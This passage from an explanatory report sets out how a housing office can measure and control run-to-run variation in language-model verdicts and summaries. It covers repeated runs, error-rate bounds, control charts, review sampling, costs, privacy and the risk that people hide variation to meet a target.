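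The office then repeats each request. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed, recommends three or five runs per case, or a pilot to find out whether extra runs are worth the cost. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) instead ties the number of runs to the uncertainty that researchers observe. The runs should cover more than one day. When Suzuki tested Gemini 3.8 Flash through both of Google's services, all five runs of each request gave the same verdict within a day, but one or two verdicts changed overnight under the same model name.

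Next, the office measures differences in the verdict and in the evidence for it. Suzuki found that the quoted evidence was less stable than the verdict in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service, but cited different passages on 23. In one case, the question was whether a study had used at least two blood glucose meters with ten measurements each. One run quoted a study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". Another quoted a different study from the same document and answered "Not satisfied", and the other three runs answered "Cannot determine". A reviewer who saw both passages would know which parts of the document to check.

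Contradictions also set a lower limit on the error rate, even without an answer key. Suppose each question has one right answer and two runs contradict each other with probability d. At least one run in each contradictory pair is wrong, so the error rate e of a single run must satisfy

2e ≥ d, or e ≥ d/2.

Two runs of Claude Haiku 5.5 through Amazon's service gave different verdicts about 10 per cent of the time. If each requirement had one correct verdict, at least about 5 per cent of the model's verdicts were wrong. The error rate could be far higher, because this calculation leaves out cases where both runs gave the same wrong verdict. Somebody has to check a sample of verdicts against the documents to find those errors.

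The office can now compare the errors with the harm they would do. If 6 per cent of 1,000 letters go to the wrong department and each mistake costs £2 of staff time, the total is £120. If only 0.5 per cent of 1,000 repair deadlines are wrong but each costs £400 in compensation, the total is £2,000. The second task needs the stronger control, although it goes wrong much less often. Some harms, such as the loss of a home, do not belong on this scale at all. The controls might look like this, with invented rates:

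| Task | Cases in which the conclusion changed | Harm if wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters by department | 12% | A day's delay | One run, with a monthly sample check |
| Extracting a repair deadline | 1% | Compensation | Software compares every date with the repair log |
| Summarising who caused a delay | 15% | The wrong party pays | Five runs; a caseworker reads the source whenever they conflict, and a random sample of the rest |
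| Recommending an eviction | 0% in tests | Loss of a home | No use of the model |

The last row has the lowest variation and the strictest control, but Khatchadourian and Franco's tiers for banks would put such a system in the top group.

The office repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, the service, the standing instructions or the type of document. Providers make changes without telling anyone, so the office also needs to repeat the tests on a regular schedule.

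### What review can catch in 1,000 summaries

In the third task in the table, the office produces 1,000 summaries and runs each request five times. In 150 cases, the runs disagree about who caused the delay. Suppose 60 of the summaries the office would have used are wrong, and 42 of those are among those 150 cases.

| | Summaries | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs conflict | 150 | 42 | 28% |
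| Runs agree | 850 | 18 | 2.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

Reviewing the 150 is a good use of time because they contain 42 of the 60 errors, while a random selection of 150 would contain about nine. But reviewers could catch at most those 42, or 70 per cent of the errors. If they missed one in five, they would catch about 34.

The other 18 errors are among the 850 summaries with no warning sign. A random check of 100 of these would find about two errors, and one time in ten it would find none. The main purpose of the check is to estimate how many errors remain, which the office would otherwise not know. If two of the 100 are wrong, the best estimate for all 850 is 17, which makes 59 with the 42 already caught. This estimate is loose, because the 850 could plausibly contain anywhere from 2 to about 60 errors.

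A second model might find some of the 18 remaining errors. Chejarla found that, on average, a model from another developer repeated 44 per cent of wrong answers to exam questions and 90 per cent of right ones. At those rates, the second model would disagree with ten of the 18 errors and 83 of the 832 correct summaries, so reviewers would read 93 more summaries to find ten errors. That estimate is probably optimistic, because errors that survive five runs may well be ones that other models also make.

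### Telling a real shift from chance

Suppose 30 out of 200 complaints had conflicting summaries last month and 38 do this month, and a reviewer wants to know whether the model has become worse. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* suggests deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, for instance two standard deviations from the original average. Factories have long used a similar method, the control chart, to decide when to stop a machine and look for a fault.

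A control chart plots the same measurement at regular intervals between two limits. The office first works out its normal rate p from a period with no known changes. If it then tests n new complaints each month, the usual limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p at 15 per cent and n at 200, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points and the limits are 7.4 and 22.6 per cent. Any count from 15 to 45 is therefore consistent with chance, including this month's 38. If the count reached 46, the office would look for a cause, such as an update or a new complaint form.

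Limits at three standard deviations keep false alarms rare, which matters because the office will look at the chart every month. A model that never changed would set off at least one false alarm in about four years out of ten with limits at two standard deviations, but in only about three years in a hundred with limits at three. The wider limits also make detection slower. If the true rate rose from 15 to 20 per cent, each month's count would have only about a one in six chance of crossing the upper limit, though a rise to 30 per cent would almost certainly show up in the first month. Many users of control charts therefore also investigate when eight results in a row fall on the same side of the average. For a steady process, this happens on a given side in fewer than one in 200 sets of eight.

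Testing the model on new complaints each month shows whether the office's work is becoming harder to summarise, but the office cannot separate that from a change in the model unless it also tests a fixed panel of the same complaints each time. Kitchenham and colleagues write that a tool tested frequently on the same material may come to recall the answers instead of working them out, which is a reason to replace some of the panel now and then.

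The formula above is too loose for a fixed panel. If 90 of 100 complaints always produce agreement and ten always produce conflict, the count will be ten every month. Even 13 would mean that something had changed, yet the formula would accept anything from 1 to 19. Comparing each complaint with itself is better. Suzuki made this kind of comparison between the two services that supplied Claude Haiku 4.5. Four requests had changing verdicts through one service and none did through the other. If the services were equally stable, all four would still fall on the same side one time in eight, which is too often to conclude that the services differ. For the cited passages, the 11-to-one split would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

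An organisation that runs its own model can sometimes do without these statistics. Suzuki built a system that gave exactly the same output at every stage when the settings and hardware stayed fixed, so any difference had to come from a deliberate change. A hash at each stage showed where the difference began. When Suzuki moved the system to another type of graphics processor, the text it read from scanned pages changed in 10 of 43 documents, and 34 of 776 verdicts changed. The office could compare outputs in the same way and reopen only the affected cases. Keeping outputs identical made simultaneous requests take 18 per cent longer in Suzuki's test, and the method works only for models that an organisation can host itself. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result.

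### Cost, privacy and legal exposure

The runs are fairly cheap. Suzuki put the cost of the commercial tests at $1,291 for at least 9,800 requests, or no more than 13 cents each, and some of those requests contained half a million characters. At that price, sending 100 complaints five times would cost at most $65. Staff time costs more. If reading one disputed summary against its source takes five minutes, the 150 in the example would take twelve and a half hours. An office that cannot spare those hours should narrow the task before it buys more runs, because finding conflicts protects people only if someone resolves them.

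Privacy is a more serious objection. Five summaries of a complaint about damp and a child's asthma put a family's medical details in five more documents. A log can leave the text out, as Tetteh and colleagues' does by default. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compares AI-written reports on disasters with human ones, describes a log with hashes, costs and lengths "but never text". If a housing office did this, it would lose the evidence a tenant needs for a challenge. A compromise is to keep the full summaries under restricted access until the time for objections has passed, then delete them and keep the hashes, the measured differences and the decision. Routine tests can avoid the problem by using public or invented documents, as in Suzuki's study, although an invented complaint is likely to be tidier than a real one.

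Managers may also fear that the record will be used against them. It could show that the office knew its summaries conflicted in 15 per cent of cases and still sent them out unchecked. That fear is justified, and careful wording of the log won't remove it. A record helps an organisation's defence only if it also shows what people did about the conflicts. Having no record is risky too, as the missing Copilot prompt in *Weber* showed. How far an opponent can demand such a record depends on the jurisdiction, and where the law requires logs, an office has to keep them. An office should take legal advice on how long to keep logs before it starts, since deleting them after a dispute begins looks much worse than a short retention period set in advance.

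### Hidden variation and false assurance

Once managers set a target for variation, staff can meet it without improving the system. They can lower the temperature, store the first answer and return it each time, or loosen the matching rule until "landlord" and "contractor" count as the same answer. If the office in the example with 1,000 summaries stored and reused the first answer to every request, the 150 conflicts would no longer appear in the record. All 60 errors would remain, and reviewers would have nothing to guide them to 42 of them.

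Attempts to suppress variation can also increase it. When Suzuki reduced the models' reasoning to the minimum, verdicts became less stable in seven of eight combinations of model and service. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, the number of requests with changing verdicts rose from 14 to 42.

The best protection is to measure accuracy separately from variation. If a change of settings lowers variation but not the number of errors found in a random check, it has only hidden the errors. An auditor can also compare the settings in the variation record with those in the live system's log, since tests at a temperature of zero are weak evidence of how a tool behaves when staff use it at 1. If a system always gives the same answer, the office can deliberately vary something, such as the wording of the request or, as Suzuki suggests, the hardware, and see which conclusions change.

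Comparing settings depends on the firm keeping an honest log. If a firm switches to stable settings for a week of testing and records that week truthfully, its log will show little variation but will describe a system it does not normally use. Unannounced tests on the live service would make this harder to do.

False assurance can arise even when nobody intends it. A manager who sees a column of zeros may forget that five matching runs still allow a rate of change of up to 45 per cent. The office could print that limit beside each zero, and put the error rate from the random check next to the rate of conflict. For the 1,000 summaries, the report would then show that 15 per cent were in conflict and that an estimated 2 per cent of those that agreed were wrong. The second figure gives reviewers some reason to keep opening the source when all five runs match.

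### Records that others can read

The published examples closest to a full variation record come from research. Suzuki has released every response from the 14 combinations of model and service, with prompts, times and hashes. Tetteh and colleagues have released the logs and settings of their analyses. Indeed's published advice on repeated runs is a method, not a set of results.

None of these sources is an organisation's record of its own live work. Suzuki used public documents and did not check which verdicts were right, so the files contain no reviewers' decisions or challenges. A housing office therefore cannot use these sources to compare its own 15 per cent with the rate at a similar organisation.

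An office could publish such a rate without releasing any of the complaints. Readers would need to know how many complaints the office used and how it chose them, how many runs it made and on which days, the matching rule, the model and service, and the result of the random check. They would also need to know which controls the office changed because of the results.
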